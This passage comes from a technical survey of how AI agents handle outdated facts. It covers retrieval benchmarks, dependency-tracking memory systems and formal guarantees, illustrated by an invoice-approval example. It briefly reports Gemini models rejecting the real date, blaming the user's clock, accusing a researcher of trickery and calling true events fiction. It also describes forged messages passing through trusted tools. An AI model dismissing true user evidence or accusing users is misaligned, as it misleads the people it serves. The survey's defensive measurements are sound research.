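The best repair also depended on the model. This table gives the percentage of correct actions in a comparison of three ways to present the conflict:

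| Model size | Both values, unmarked | Both values, with dates and sources | Old value removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| 1.7 billion | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 billion | 41% | 95% | 100% |

All these models are small, and the "tool" was text in the prompt, not a working calendar. The fault is also not limited to memory, since the three smaller models relied on the same wrong value more when it appeared as a document than as a memory.

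*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests retrieval from a store that holds both old and new versions of real facts. The benchmark has 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as the team a cyclist rides for, and the reported results come from 468 of them. An ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of questions.

Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but this didn't always help the model that read them. GLM-4.6's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.7%, while Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 55.8% to 32.9%. The old version was still in the context, and the text showed no dates.

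Murshed isolated the effect with two stores that returned the same first result for every question. One had overwritten the old versions. The other had kept them, so they could appear lower in the list:

| Model reading the results | Old versions overwritten | Old versions kept | Old versions kept, with years shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.3% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 97.9% | 68.4% | 95.7% |

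Leaving the old versions in lowered one model's score by 65.6 points and the other's by 29.5, and showing the year recovered nearly all of the loss. For the office, this is a reason to keep Ana's February record with its dates rather than delete it, provided the dates are right.

The order of the results also mattered. Sorting by date had lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 22.9 points compared with the unsorted search. When Murshed reversed the order in which the model read the results, sorting raised the score by 13.9 points. When the store held only one version of each fact, reversing the order changed no answers.

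Murshed also tested memory systems on 150 facts. One of them, Graphiti, correctly marked most replaced facts as invalid when it stored the new ones, but its default search setting ignored the marks, so updating the memory did not reliably change the answers. When Murshed made the search use the marks, the share of questions for which it ranked the current fact first rose from 34.7% to 83.3%, and the accuracy of the model reading the results rose from 59.3% to 89.3%.

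### Code for the wrong version

Coding agents constantly encounter changed facts because software libraries rename or remove functions and alter their inputs. An agent looks up a function only if it suspects it needs to, so much of what it writes comes from its weights.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) tested models' knowledge of 29 versions of three Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It compared stable functions, which stayed the same in every version, with evolving ones. Answering without tools or reasoning, GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3% on stable functions and 86.1% on evolving ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3% and 82.4%. In a separate check on PyTorch, reasoning raised models' scores, but the gap between stable and evolving functions still widened in newer releases.

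Stating the required version did not improve accuracy. Adding a description of the function raised it by 10 to 20 points, although some of that gain may have come from clarifying which function the code needed.

When the models had to list a function's inputs, typically 6% to 14% of the inputs they listed belonged to a different version. Some of these errors aren't stale beliefs, because many projects deliberately stay on an old version, and an agent that writes the newest form can be wrong too. The agent needs to know what was true of each version, much as the office agent needs to know who ran finance in February.

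Models rarely picked a function from the wrong version. Instead, they fell back on familiar functions that exist in most versions. Code that uses these functions can pass automatic checks and run, so neither the agent nor the operator gets an error that would prompt a search.

Telling a model about a change helps, but not reliably. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a short note about each of 270 real changes to functions in Python libraries. The models at least partly adopted the change in 74.64% of cases, and 42.55% of that code ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%. When models did not adopt the change, they used the old function in only 16.4% of those cases and more often left out the new one, so outdated knowledge was not the main visible fault. The models tested, which include CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, are well behind current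 ones.

One case in *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) shows that search doesn't always solve the problem of stale beliefs. The coding assistant Zencoder failed a task even though it could search the internet for the correct call. The task needed a mathematical function that is in one library or another depending on the version.

### Disputes about the date

The evidence that assistants argue about the date is mostly anecdotal. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user quotes the model's reasoning about a script. The model called dates in 2025 "far in the future" and blamed a fault in the user's system clock. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 would not accept that it was 2025 when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day before release. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the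 model's training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. It accused Karpathy of trickery, then apologised once it could look up current information.

*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a less visible case, from a writer who used the same model to edit a newsletter. The summary of the model's reasoning referred to true events from 2025 as "a purely fictional scenario", and the model kept editing. ChatGPT also rejected a true premise when it denied Maduro's capture. Training a model to resist premises more often could therefore make this error more common.

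These stories show that the failure happens but not how often. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tests a narrower question, whether telling a model the date changes what it assumes. It compares the year a model states with the year its verb tenses imply. For example, a model that continues "In 2027 there" with "will" treats 2027 as the future. Across 351 target years, a prompt successfully changed the stated year 94.6% of the time but the implied year only 1.7% of the time. Finetuning on text with shifted years brought the implied year to the target in only one of eight models.

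This is another gap between what a model states and what it assumes, though the study measured word choice in fairly small models, not actions. An operator should still put the date in the system prompt, but a correct answer to "What year is it?" doesn't prove that the agent will use that year when planning.

### Signs in the log

When an agent acts wrongly, an operator should first check whether the action would have been correct at an earlier date. A stale belief produces an answer that used to be right, while poor reasoning can produce almost any wrong answer. If the agent sends invoice 17 to Ana, who used to approve large invoices, an old belief is the likely cause. Sending it to the head of sales, who has never approved them, probably has some other cause.

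Several other signs should raise suspicion:

| Sign in the log | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Separate runs give the same outdated value. | A belief in the weights or the store, since random slips would vary more |
| The agent retrieves Ben's notice, and a later step uses Ana's name. | The agent found the new fact but did not apply it. |
| The reasoning dismisses new evidence as a clock fault, fiction or a trick. | The agent is protecting an old belief. |
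| The agent acts on a fact that changes often without looking it up. | It had no reason to doubt what it remembered. |
| The agent reads a value, changes something that affects it, and reuses the first reading. | The observation has expired. |
| Code uses inputs from another version of a library. | The agent has mixed up versions. |

If the log instead shows that the agent gave Ben's name, quoted the approval rule and the amount correctly, and still concluded that the invoice needed no approval, the agent had current facts but reasoned incorrectly from them.

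An agent may hold a stale belief even when its log shows none of these signs. As Sun and He found, an answer can depend on an old fact without mentioning it, and outdated code can run without errors.

### Replaying the failed step

The operator can test a suspected cause by replaying the step in a copy of the system that can't send real invoices. They can change one thing at a time and run each version, including the original, several times.

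| Change before replaying | If the invoice now goes to Ben | If it still goes to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| State just before the decision that Ben took over from Ana on 1 March | The agent lacked the fact or had failed to use it. | The old belief is strong, or the reasoning is at fault. |
| Remove every record that names Ana as the current head | One of those records was the cause. | The belief probably comes from the weights. |
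| Show the date on every record | The agent could not tell which record was newer. | A date may be wrong, or the agent is ignoring dates. |

Another version replaces Ana and Ben with invented people whom the model cannot know from training. If the agent then follows the handover correctly, its stored belief about Ana was probably the obstacle. If it sends the invoice to the invented predecessor, it has trouble applying a handover to an invoice, whoever is involved.

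The operator should also test the agent in the three ways Chao and colleagues did, each in a new conversation: ask it who runs finance, ask it to send Ana a reminder about invoice 17, and give it an invoice without naming anyone. Some test cases should involve no change.

Testing whether an agent acts on expired observations requires changing the facts while it works. The operator can let the agent read the staff directory, change the head of finance listed there before the agent reaches the approval step, and see whether it reads the directory again. For the test to be fair, the agent needs some way to notice the change, such as a new modification date on the directory or a rule that it must check the approver immediately before sending an invoice.

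## Keeping an agent's stored memory consistent

When a replay shows that an old note misled the agent, someone can correct the note. But the agent may also have drawn conclusions from it and made plans based on them, and these need correcting too. A memory store can list the reasons for each record, so a program can trace what depended on the note, as Doyle's truth maintenance system did. The procedure has six steps:

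1. Write each record with its date, its source and the other records it rests on.
2. Match new evidence to the old records it affects.
3. Mark each of those records as current, superseded or unresolved.
4. Follow the recorded reasons to everything that rests on a changed record.
5. Recheck what that search finds.
6. Let the agent act only on current records.

### Stopping a scheduled payment

Suppose the office agent hears about Ben late. He takes over on 1 March, but the agent doesn't read the notice until 4 March. On 2 March it sends invoice 17 to Ana, who signs it, and the agent schedules the payment for 5 March. It is due to pay invoice 12 the same day, another large invoice, which Ana signed on 20 February. The last column shows each record's status once the agent has read the notice:

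| Record | Source | Rests on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana is head of finance. | Staff notice, 3 February | | Superseded from 1 March |
| 2. The head of finance approves invoices above 10,000 euros. | Finance policy | | Current |
| 3. Invoice 17 is for 12,000 euros. | The invoice | | Current |
| 4. Ana signed invoice 17 on 2 March. | Approval form | | Current |
| 5. Invoice 17 has a valid approval. | Agent's conclusion | 1 (as of 2 March), 2, 3, 4 | Unresolved |
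| 6. Pay invoice 17 on 5 March. | Agent's plan | 5 | Unresolved, on hold |
| 7. Ana signed invoice 12 on 20 February. | Approval form | | Current |
| 8. Invoice 12 has a valid approval. | Agent's conclusion | 1 (as of 20 February), 2, 7 | Current |
| 9. Pay invoice 12 on 5 March. | Agent's plan | 8 | Current |
| 10. Ben has been head of finance since 1 March. | Staff notice, read on 4 March | | Current |

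The notice supersedes record 1, which stays in the store because it is still true of February. Record 5 depended on Ana holding the post on 2 March, so it becomes unresolved, and so does the payment. The agent also has to suspend the payment in the payment system, because changing a record does not cancel an instruction the agent has already sent. It then rechecks the approval, finds that Ana no longer held the post when she signed, and sends the invoice to Ben. If he signs, the agent records his approval and schedules the payment again.

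The program uses the dates to decide which payment to hold. If both approvals depended only on "Ana is head of finance", with no date, it would hold both payments. If it dated the handover to 4 March, when the agent read the notice, it would hold neither.

Ben may be away on 4 March and leave the recheck unfinished. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends carrying failed checks forward into the next revision, so that invoice 17 stays on the to-do list even if no later message mentions it.

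### Tether: writing down reasons at the time of the check

In Doyle's system, the problem solver reported every inference it made. An office agent works from emails and documents, so something has to extract the dependency links from text. Several systems from autumn 2026 attempt this, including Tether, PACMI and StateGraph, whose papers all have Yiqi Wang as first author.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, designed Tether for agents that verify and publish things such as software. One of their test histories shows how it handles a change:

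1. A user pastes a document stating that the library grouse v2 uses the model aspen v3, which depends on the signing key onyx v4. The agent verifies all three, and they pass.
2. After the session, a language model writes a record of each result: passed, failed or not established. It adds the exact versions that the result rests on.
3. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that onyx v4 is no longer valid. The writing model changes the key's record and leaves the other two alone.
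4. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2. A search finds the record that it passed, and nothing about the key.
5. Before the agent sees that record, a program follows its links through the whole store, reaches the failed key and shows the result as "not established".
6. The agent verifies the library again, finds that it fails and does not publish it.

The program withdraws the old result without claiming the opposite, which is a form of contraction. It repeats the calculation at every reading instead of saving the outcome. When the researchers saved the outcome, the share of failing dependents that the agent published rose from 0.3% to 2.0%, because the writing model later treated the saved values as if someone had stated them.

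The main test used 60 generated worlds of software, research and manufacturing objects, with 2,903 decisions about whether to publish. The table covers seven ways of handling memory. The middle column gives the share of objects that the agent published although something they depended on had failed:

| Memory | Failing dependents published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
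| The same records without links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0, an existing memory system | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem, an existing memory system | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Withdraw every earlier result after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

A-Mem and Graphiti were fairly safe mainly because the agent rechecked most objects anyway. A larger context helped less than links did. When the writing model and the agent both had the whole store in context but no links, the agent still published 25% of the failing dependents.

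In this test, the user stated the relations in the same message that asked for verification, and the writing model recovered 99.8% of the links. Wang and colleagues then put the relations in a separate session. When that session came before the verification, the model recovered 84% of the links and the agent published 9.4% of the failing dependents. When it came afterwards, the model recovered 66% of the links and the agent published 22.1% of the failing dependents. Almost all the failures came from missing links. The agent published 1 of the 370 failing objects with a complete chain and 40 of the 81 with an incomplete chain.

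The office is closer to this harder version, since the approval rule, the invoice and the staff notice arrive separately. The writing model also has to be good. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in both roles, the agent published 30% of failing dependents in the main test, partly because the model often didn't record a failure the user had mentioned in passing. Even the harder version states every relation explicitly, so it doesn't test links a model would have to infer.

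### PACMI: following links supplied by hand

Instead of Tether's single withdrawal, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, use four states for records: active, in need of verification, kept only as history, and superseded. Suppose an agent recommends a hotel based on a record that it has rooms, then uses the recommendation in a booking plan. When the hotel sells out, the room record becomes superseded, the recommendation needs verification, and the plan is kept as history. A similar record that doesn't depend on the hotel's rooms stays active.

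The benchmark has 100 cases and 300 questions. PACMI answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for a version of A-Mem. Its whole lead came from the 100 questions that contained an outdated assumption, which PACMI checks for separately. Without that check, errors on those questions rose from 3 to 50. Without link-following, total errors rose only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had six old records and the model usually saw five entries, so it had most of the evidence anyway.

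The researchers supplied the links by hand, which leaves the hardest step untested. Every case also has the same chain of three records, and the news affects all three. A program that withdrew everything on the chain would therefore find every affected record, and the test could not show whether it withdraws too much. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

The benchmark results are a good reason to keep old records. A method that overwrote them correctly answered only 42% of questions about the past, while PACMI correctly answered all of them.

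### StateGraph and TRACE: inferring the links

StateGraph tries to find links that nobody stated. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent plans a review for 3 p.m. on Friday because the user is free that afternoon. The user later mentions a Friday afternoon flight. This contradicts the record that the user is free, but the user doesn't mention the review.

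StateGraph first looks for pairs of records that might be linked, using clues such as a shared task, a shared time or the word "because". A language model then judges whether the second record would still hold if the first no longer did and everything else stayed the same. If it would not, the link is strict. If the first record only contributes to the second, or other evidence would be enough, the link is weak. If the first record makes no difference, there is no link.

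When a record fails, StateGraph withdraws strictly linked records and marks weakly linked ones as uncertain, except where a record of either kind still has independent support. It does not follow links beyond a weakly linked record. It sends any action that relies on a failed record back to the agent for replanning.

TRACE, from Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, addresses a different moment, when an agent rejoins a team that has changed the shared work in its absence. The agent's old itinerary may still name a hotel that its colleagues have replaced. The two systems compare as follows:

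| | StateGraph | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | As new information arrives | When an agent returns |
| Source of the links | A model proposes links and tests them with the counterfactual question | Recorded replacements, plus a model that looks for later events that undermine an old record and then verifies each one |
| What the agent may use | Current records; it must clarify or recompute uncertain ones | Records that pass checks of permission, date, relevance to the task and source |
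| If support is missing | It blocks or replans the action | It blocks the return or starts with an empty memory if the records can't cover the agent's open duties |

StateGraph's developers wrote 50 test cases, including 40 in which a change should spread to other records. On those 40, StateGraph scored 79.5 for identifying the affected records, on a scale where 100 means no misses and no false alarms. CUPMem, the prototype from the STALE study, scored 64.3. StateGraph's rate of wrongful withdrawal was 5.2% and its miss rate was 10.8%, compared with 10.6% and 29.6% for CUPMem. Without the counterfactual question, StateGraph's rate of wrongful withdrawal rose to 19.0%.

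The links were less accurate, with a score of 61.7. The search for candidates found only 62.5% of the true links, although a missing link does no harm if the record at its end would have stayed current anyway. People also found the links hard to classify, and their agreement on the type of dependency was 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The same model proposes and checks the links, so it can repeat its own mistakes. The benchmark includes 36 cases with consequences for an action, but Wang and colleagues omitted those results because the records were incomplete. No one has yet measured how often StateGraph would stop a payment like the one for invoice 17.

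TRACE helped most when an update undermined an old record without referring to it. In STALE scenarios of this kind, it raised accuracy over the best simple policy from 30.0% to 52.3% with a Qwen model, from 70.3% to 88.8% with Gemini and from 26.9% to 54.4% with DeepSeek. Removing the search for unstated conflicts lowered accuracy with Qwen by 25.8 percentage points. On a smaller set, CUPMem was more accurate than TRACE (80.6% against 58.9%) but used four times as many tokens. TRACE gave no consistent benefit when updates explicitly referred to what they replaced.

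Another test compared TRACE with two simpler policies. An agent that restarts with an empty memory loses all the valid records along with the stale ones, and an agent that restores everything keeps both. TRACE kept 92.6% to 98.3% of the valid information and rejected 98.4% to 99.5% of the stale information, depending on the model.

### Withdrawing too little or too much

If the program keeps a dependent record it should have withdrawn, the company pays invoice 17 without a valid approval. Withdrawing a sound record makes the company pay invoice 12 late. Wang and colleagues measured both errors by removing some of Tether's links and, separately, adding false ones. With 5% of the links removed, the agent published 5.8% of failing dependents, and with 20% removed, it published 21.2%. Adding 20% more links, all false, left safety unchanged but raised the number of checks per unaffected object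 from 0.15 to 0.30. An agent should therefore record a doubtful link when rechecking takes little work.

Tether can still withdraw sound results unnecessarily. It withdraws a result whenever the store mentions a newer version of something the result depends on, even if the old version still works. This affected 9.6% of the sound results. A successful recheck doesn't clear the warning, so the agent has to repeat the recheck each time it needs the result.

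A program can also reject a sound record because the record's list of reasons is incomplete. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that the model writing a memory may leave out earlier evidence that supports it. When the listed reasons fail, the program should mark the record as unresolved and look for other support before dropping it.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked how many links a program needs. They distinguished records that depended on a corrected fact when the agent wrote them, records whose right answer changes with the correction, and records whose stored answer is now wrong. In their main test, only about a quarter of the dependent records were wrong after a correction. The others often had enough support from elsewhere to stay correct.

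A language model listed only the records that materially supported each conclusion. The resulting links captured about half of the dependent records in the longest chains, but that half included 95% to 100% of the wrong ones. Repairs that followed these links were nearly as accurate as repairs that followed the complete set. In live runs, the agent re-derived 44% to 57% fewer conclusions when it used similar sets of links.

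The program's choice of links matters. Random sets with the same number of true and false links reached only about two thirds of the wrong records. The model did better because it nearly always kept a certificate, a set of reasons that guarantees the conclusion by itself. For example, if invoice 17 can go to Ana either because she is head of finance or because the printing arrangement stands, each reason is a certificate.

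Testing whether a conclusion would fail without one particular reason can miss links when the conclusion has more support than it needs. Suppose a conclusion needs two of four conditions, and three hold. No single failure would change the conclusion, so the test records no links, and the agent gets no warning if two of those three later fail. In the experiments, links chosen this way reached 83% to 85% of the wrong records. StateGraph uses a similar test but would keep these reasons as weak links. When the last support fails, it would mark the conclusion as uncertain, but it would not pass the warning to records further down the chain.

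The saving disappears when a record needs every one of its reasons. In a public test where answers came from chains of lookups, 94% to 100% of the dependent records changed after an update. The approval of invoice 17 is similar. It needs Ana's post, the rule, the amount and her signature, so the agent should record all four. Fewer repairs don't always mean fewer tokens overall. In the main test, one model used about 100,000 tokens per episode to reason about the links and saved about 2,500 in repairs.

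### Rechecking the affected records

An agent can detect that a conclusion is out of date and then replace it with another wrong one. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detection and replacement separately on values that an assistant works out from a person's records, such as a list of important contacts. When the person redefined "important" and similar terms, a memory system that detected none of the changes gave the right value for 7.5% of the changed items. A system that detected nearly every change and used Qwen3.5-9B to recompute the values got 6.7% right.

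Four open-weight models recalculated at most 25% of such values correctly, while ordinary code that applied the exact definition got at least 91% right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 91.8% when it saw every relevant record, but used up to 44,357 tokens for one value. For the office, code should compare the amount, the approval limit, and the signature and handover dates, while the language model can handle the parts that need interpretation.

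A stored value can become outdated even when none of the records it cites has changed. Suppose the agent keeps a list of large invoices awaiting approval, with links to the invoices on it. A new invoice for 14,000 euros belongs on the list, but the list has no link to it. Xu and colleagues found that tracking only the cited records missed 16.9% of the changed items after ordinary revisions and 32.4% after a change of definition. Most of the misses involved records that arrived later or fell outside a time window. Watching every source in full missed at most 0.6% of changed items but triggered a recheck of more than 99% of the unchanged ones. A list like this should therefore be linked to the whole invoice folder and the current rule, and code can rebuild it with little computation whenever either changes. Conclusions that depend on time also need a scheduled recheck, because an invoice can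 become overdue without any new record.

### Enforcing the marks

As Murshed's test of Graphiti showed, marking a stored memory as outdated has no effect unless the search takes the mark into account. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems an old policy that permitted a harmful action and a new one that forbade it. With Graphiti's default settings, and with Mem0 after they switched off its filter, searches returned both policies and ranked the revoked one first. The agents saw the text of the policies but not the marks, and took the harmful action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

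Telling the agents to ignore superseded facts lowered this only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was superseded. Filtering out revoked records before the agent read them lowered it to zero, but such a filter works only if somebody has marked the record as revoked. When the researchers supplied the change as plain text, three of the five systems marked the old policy in none of nine scenarios, and the best marked it in six.

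The researchers then built a guard that checks records as the agent reads them. An early version used the order of the search results to judge which record was newer. On one system it withheld the current policy and showed the revoked one, which raised the rate of harmful actions from 0% to 100%. When the guard can't determine which record is newer, it now keeps both and reports the conflict. An office agent that finds two undated notices, one naming Ana and one naming Ben, should likewise report the conflict and hold the payment until somebody answers.

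The revoked policies came from the organisation itself, so an agent that checked only their source would have accepted them. An agent needs to check both where a record came from and whether it still applies.

### How far to trust the source

Some memory systems give each message a reliability weight instead of accepting or rejecting it. The benefit depends on how often the messages conflict. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) found that a system that updated probabilities did no better on ordinary conversations than one that accepted the latest statement. *CALM* (2026) reports a small gain on another test of long conversations, from 78.4% without weights to 79.6% with source-dependent weights.

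Singh then wrote 60 scenarios with contradictory statements and had a model judge each statement's reliability from its wording, so that "I think" counted for less than "confirmed". Singh designed four of the five kinds of scenario so that confident statements tended to be true. In those four, this method answered every question correctly, compared with 67% for believing the latest statement and 90% for a language model that read all the statements. In the fifth kind, where the confident statements were false, the method got every answer wrong.

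Anyone can write confidently, so wording is a poor basis for trust. Deliberately false messages in an official tone received an average reliability of 0.96. Singh's remedy is to set a ceiling for each channel and let the wording only lower the weight:

r = min(reliability of the channel, reliability suggested by the wording)

When there are two possible answers, a message of reliability r multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by r/(1 − r). Suppose an office agent gives a probability of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9, that Felix is head of finance, and then receives a forged email saying so. At a reliability of 0.96, the email multiplies the odds by 24 and raises the probability to 0.73. If the company caps the reliability of outside email at 0.2, the email multiplies the odds by 0.25 and lowers the probability to 0.03. More copies lower it further. In Singh's simulation, 50 false messages from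 a channel with this cap never overturned a belief based on four trusted messages.

The formula is too harsh on weak sources, because any message with a reliability below 0.5 counts against the claim it contains. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a reliability ceiling of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. A source that provides no information should have a reliability of 0.5, which leaves the odds unchanged. An outside email about a new head of finance could still be right, so the agent should check the staff directory before changing its records.

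A source's ceiling also has to apply to anything the agent derives from that source. If the agent summarises the forged email in its own notes and later treats those notes as an internal source, it will trust the false claim as much as the company's own records. In Singh's tests, false messages that passed through a trusted tool succeeded every time, and keeping the original source's low ceiling stopped them. Singh labelled the sources in advance and left automatic tracking to future work. A note that names Felix should therefore list the outside email as its source, and so should any payment plan based on the note.

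## Which consistency guarantees each method can give

Some of the methods for correcting the office agent come with theorems, and others only with test scores. A guarantee can have one of four strengths:

- **Proved:** a theorem shows that the result always holds under stated assumptions.
- **By construction:** a program always produces the result if it receives the right input. A directory with a single entry for the head of finance can't name both Ana and Ben, but only if the agent has understood that "finance chief" means the same post.
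- **Measured:** tests show how often the result holds for certain models and tasks.
- **None:** the method has no way to produce the result, or nobody has shown that it does.

The table grades each method on six demands. For retrieval and the memory store, the grades apply to the records the system gives the model. The model may still misread or ignore those records, so we can measure how often its answers meet a demand but cannot guarantee that they will.

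| Demand | Weight editing | Further training | Retrieval | Memory store with recorded reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts the new fact | Measured | Measured | Measured, since the search may miss the page | Proved for a store of simple triples |
| It avoids contradictions | Measured, with frequent failures | Measured in part | By construction for recorded replacements, otherwise measured | By construction, if the agent finds every conflicting record |
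| Unrelated beliefs stay | Measured | Measured | By construction for other documents | Proved, if the links are complete and the checks are sound |
| Consequences follow | Measured, with frequent failures | Measured | Measured | By construction for withdrawing old conclusions, if the links exist; measured for drawing new ones |
| The agent can withdraw a belief | None | None | By construction for the page, none for the weights | By construction for the record, none for the weights |
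| The agent keeps the past | None for a plain edit | Measured, with dated documents | By construction, if the old page stays and its dates are right | By construction, if the dates are right |

The mathematical guarantees of weight editing cover only the edited layer's outputs. ROME's formula makes one layer produce exactly the chosen output, and the ideal form of AlphaEdit leaves that layer's outputs for the protected keys exactly as they were. Later layers turn these outputs into an answer, so only tests can show whether the model answers "Ben".

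### Kumiho's proofs

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) contains the most ambitious proofs about an agent's memory. It describes Kumiho, a memory system that Park's company offers as a cloud service.

Kumiho keeps a series of versions for each item, such as the post of head of finance, and never alters an old version. A tag marks the current version. When Ben takes over from Ana, the program writes a new version, records that it supersedes Ana's and moves the tag to it. The agent's beliefs are the contents of all the tagged versions, written as triples such as (head of finance, summary, Ben).

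Park argues that these operations satisfy the AGM postulates of success, inclusion, vacuity, consistency and extensionality, in versions suited to belief bases. Park also argues that they satisfy relevance and a similar postulate called core-retainment. Kumiho violates the recovery postulate on purpose. The software passed all 49 of Park's test scenarios.

The proofs are short because they assume that no triple implies or contradicts any other. In Kumiho's logic, "the head of finance is Ben" is consistent with "the head of finance is Ana", because nothing limits a post to one holder. Vacuity then requires the agent to keep both beliefs, but moving the tag drops the one about Ana. The same happens in Park's own example, in which a user who preferred warm colours now prefers cool ones. Replacing a value, the operation the office needs most, therefore breaks a postulate that Park claims to have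 proved. A rule of one holder per post would make the two values conflict and remove this problem, but consistency would then depend on the agent finding every record that conflicts with the news.

Relevance also fails when one version holds several beliefs. Suppose Ana's entry includes the finance office's phone number. If the agent withdraws the belief about Ana's post, Kumiho removes the tag from the whole version, which withdraws the phone number too. Relevance allows this only if the number helps to imply that Ana holds the post, and independent triples never help to imply each other. Park concedes this but treats storage in the same version as enough of a connection. Storing one belief per item, which Kumiho allows, avoids the problem.

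The proofs also leave several tasks to the agent or to later work:

- **Choosing the record.** The agent decides which item the news concerns. If it files Ben under a new item called "finance chief", Ana's entry stays current.
- **Withdrawing a conclusion.** Kumiho removes only records that state the unwanted belief outright. If the agent withdraws "Ana approves invoice 17" but keeps Ana's post, the approval rule and the amount, a model reading the store can draw the same conclusion again.
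- **Following consequences.** A search lists the records that depend on a changed one, up to ten links away by default. The agent then decides what to do about them.
- **Hiding old versions.** A superseded version that still has another tag, such as "initial", can appear in search results beside the current one.
- **Meeting the supplementary postulates.** Park leaves these open. They call for an entrenchment ranking, and none of the candidates (how recent a belief is, how many others depend on it, how confident a model is in it) is clearly right.

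### Six conditions for a correct memory

Orogat (2026), in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, starts from the other end, with what a correct memory should do. The proposal, Governed Evolving Memory, sets six conditions:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| C1. Query soundness | A search returns the most recent value as current, and older values only when the question asks about the past. |
| C2. Transition soundness | Every change follows the store's policies, and none makes a superseded value current again. |
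| C3. Dependency consistency | A change to one item triggers a review of the items linked to it. |
| C4. Provenance | Revising or archiving an item does not erase where its contents came from. |
| C5. Bounded size | The active part of the store stays within a set limit, and the agent can still recover what it archives. |
| C6. Adaptation | Each time the agent reads an item, that item becomes less likely to fade. |

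Orogat also argues that ordinary databases cannot meet these conditions, but calls the arguments "structural claims, not theorems". Some are true almost by definition. For example, a search that never changes the store can't meet C6, which requires every search to change it. In Orogat's prototype, MemState, the data model supplies C1 to C4, and the operations on it supply C5 and C6.

A store could meet all six conditions and still mislead the office agent. The conditions don't rule out contradictions between unlinked items, such as an entry naming Ben as head of finance and a separate note that large invoices go to Ana. C3 requires a review but doesn't guarantee that its result is correct. C6 protects whatever the agent reads often, so Ana's old entry could remain because the agent keeps using it. C1 can also go wrong if "most recent" refers to when a notice arrived, since a delayed notice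 about Ben could then replace Carla's entry.

### Repairs that do no new damage

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* proves theorems about repairing a store. The theorems assume a complete record of the dependencies between items, with no loops.

After a change, the program marks every changed source, every item that failed an earlier check, and everything that depends on either. If the agent edits only marked items, every unmarked item still passes its checks. If the marked items pass too, the whole store is consistent with its rules.

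The next problem is deciding which of the agent's proposed edits to accept. Suppose Ben has replaced Ana as head of finance. The store still lists Ana as head, but someone has already corrected the entry for invoice 17 so that it goes to Ben. The agent proposes to make the two entries consistent by sending the invoice to Ana. A check that only compares the two entries will accept this edit, leaving the store with two errors instead of one.

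Under a rule called ancestral acceptance, the program accepts an item only if that item and everything it depends on pass their checks. Here the entry for the head of finance fails its check against the staff notice, so the program also rejects the edit to the invoice, which depends on it. This rule provably never makes a correct item wrong, provided that the sources and rules determine a single right value for each item and the checks catch any other value.

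The researchers replayed edits that two language models had proposed in test projects. Of 130 proposals from DeepSeek Flash, accepting everything introduced new errors in 13 cases, and checking each item only against the items directly above it did so in 5. Ancestral acceptance introduced none and improved the store in 67 cases. Rejecting a whole proposal if any check failed also introduced none, but improved the store in only 48. None of the 114 proposals from GLM-5.3-Flash did any damage, but ancestral acceptance blocked some correct edits, which raised the average share of wrong items from 0.013 to 0.018.

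Real checks sometimes pass a bad value. If this happens with probability αⱼ for check j, then:

chance that a repair spoils a given correct item ≤ the sum of αⱼ over that item and everything it depends on

With five such checks, each wrong 2% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%, even if the checks tend to fail together. This works well for rules that code can evaluate, such as whether the approver matches the directory. A language model has to judge whether an email announces a handover, and somebody has to measure how often that model is wrong.

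### How missing links add up

These proofs require every link in a chain of dependencies, and a longer chain is more likely to be missing one. If a program finds each link with probability 0.9, and its misses are independent, it finds all the links in a five-link chain with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. To raise that to 95%, it would have to find each link about 99% of the time. If the misses are not independent, the probability of finding the whole chain could be anywhere from 50%, if no chain has more than one miss, to 90%, if the program always misses either all five links or none.

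In the same study, a language model built three dependency records for each of six workspaces. It found 414 of 426 dependencies (97%), and 15 of the 18 records were complete. If the misses had occurred independently at that rate, only about half the records would have been complete. All 12 misses came from one workspace, where the model overlooked the same four links in all three records, so running the extraction again would have been a poor way to find them.

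An agent can avoid a long chain by going back to the sources before it acts. For example, before paying invoice 17, it can look up who ran finance on the date of the approval, which takes one step however many notes lie in between.

### Training as belief change

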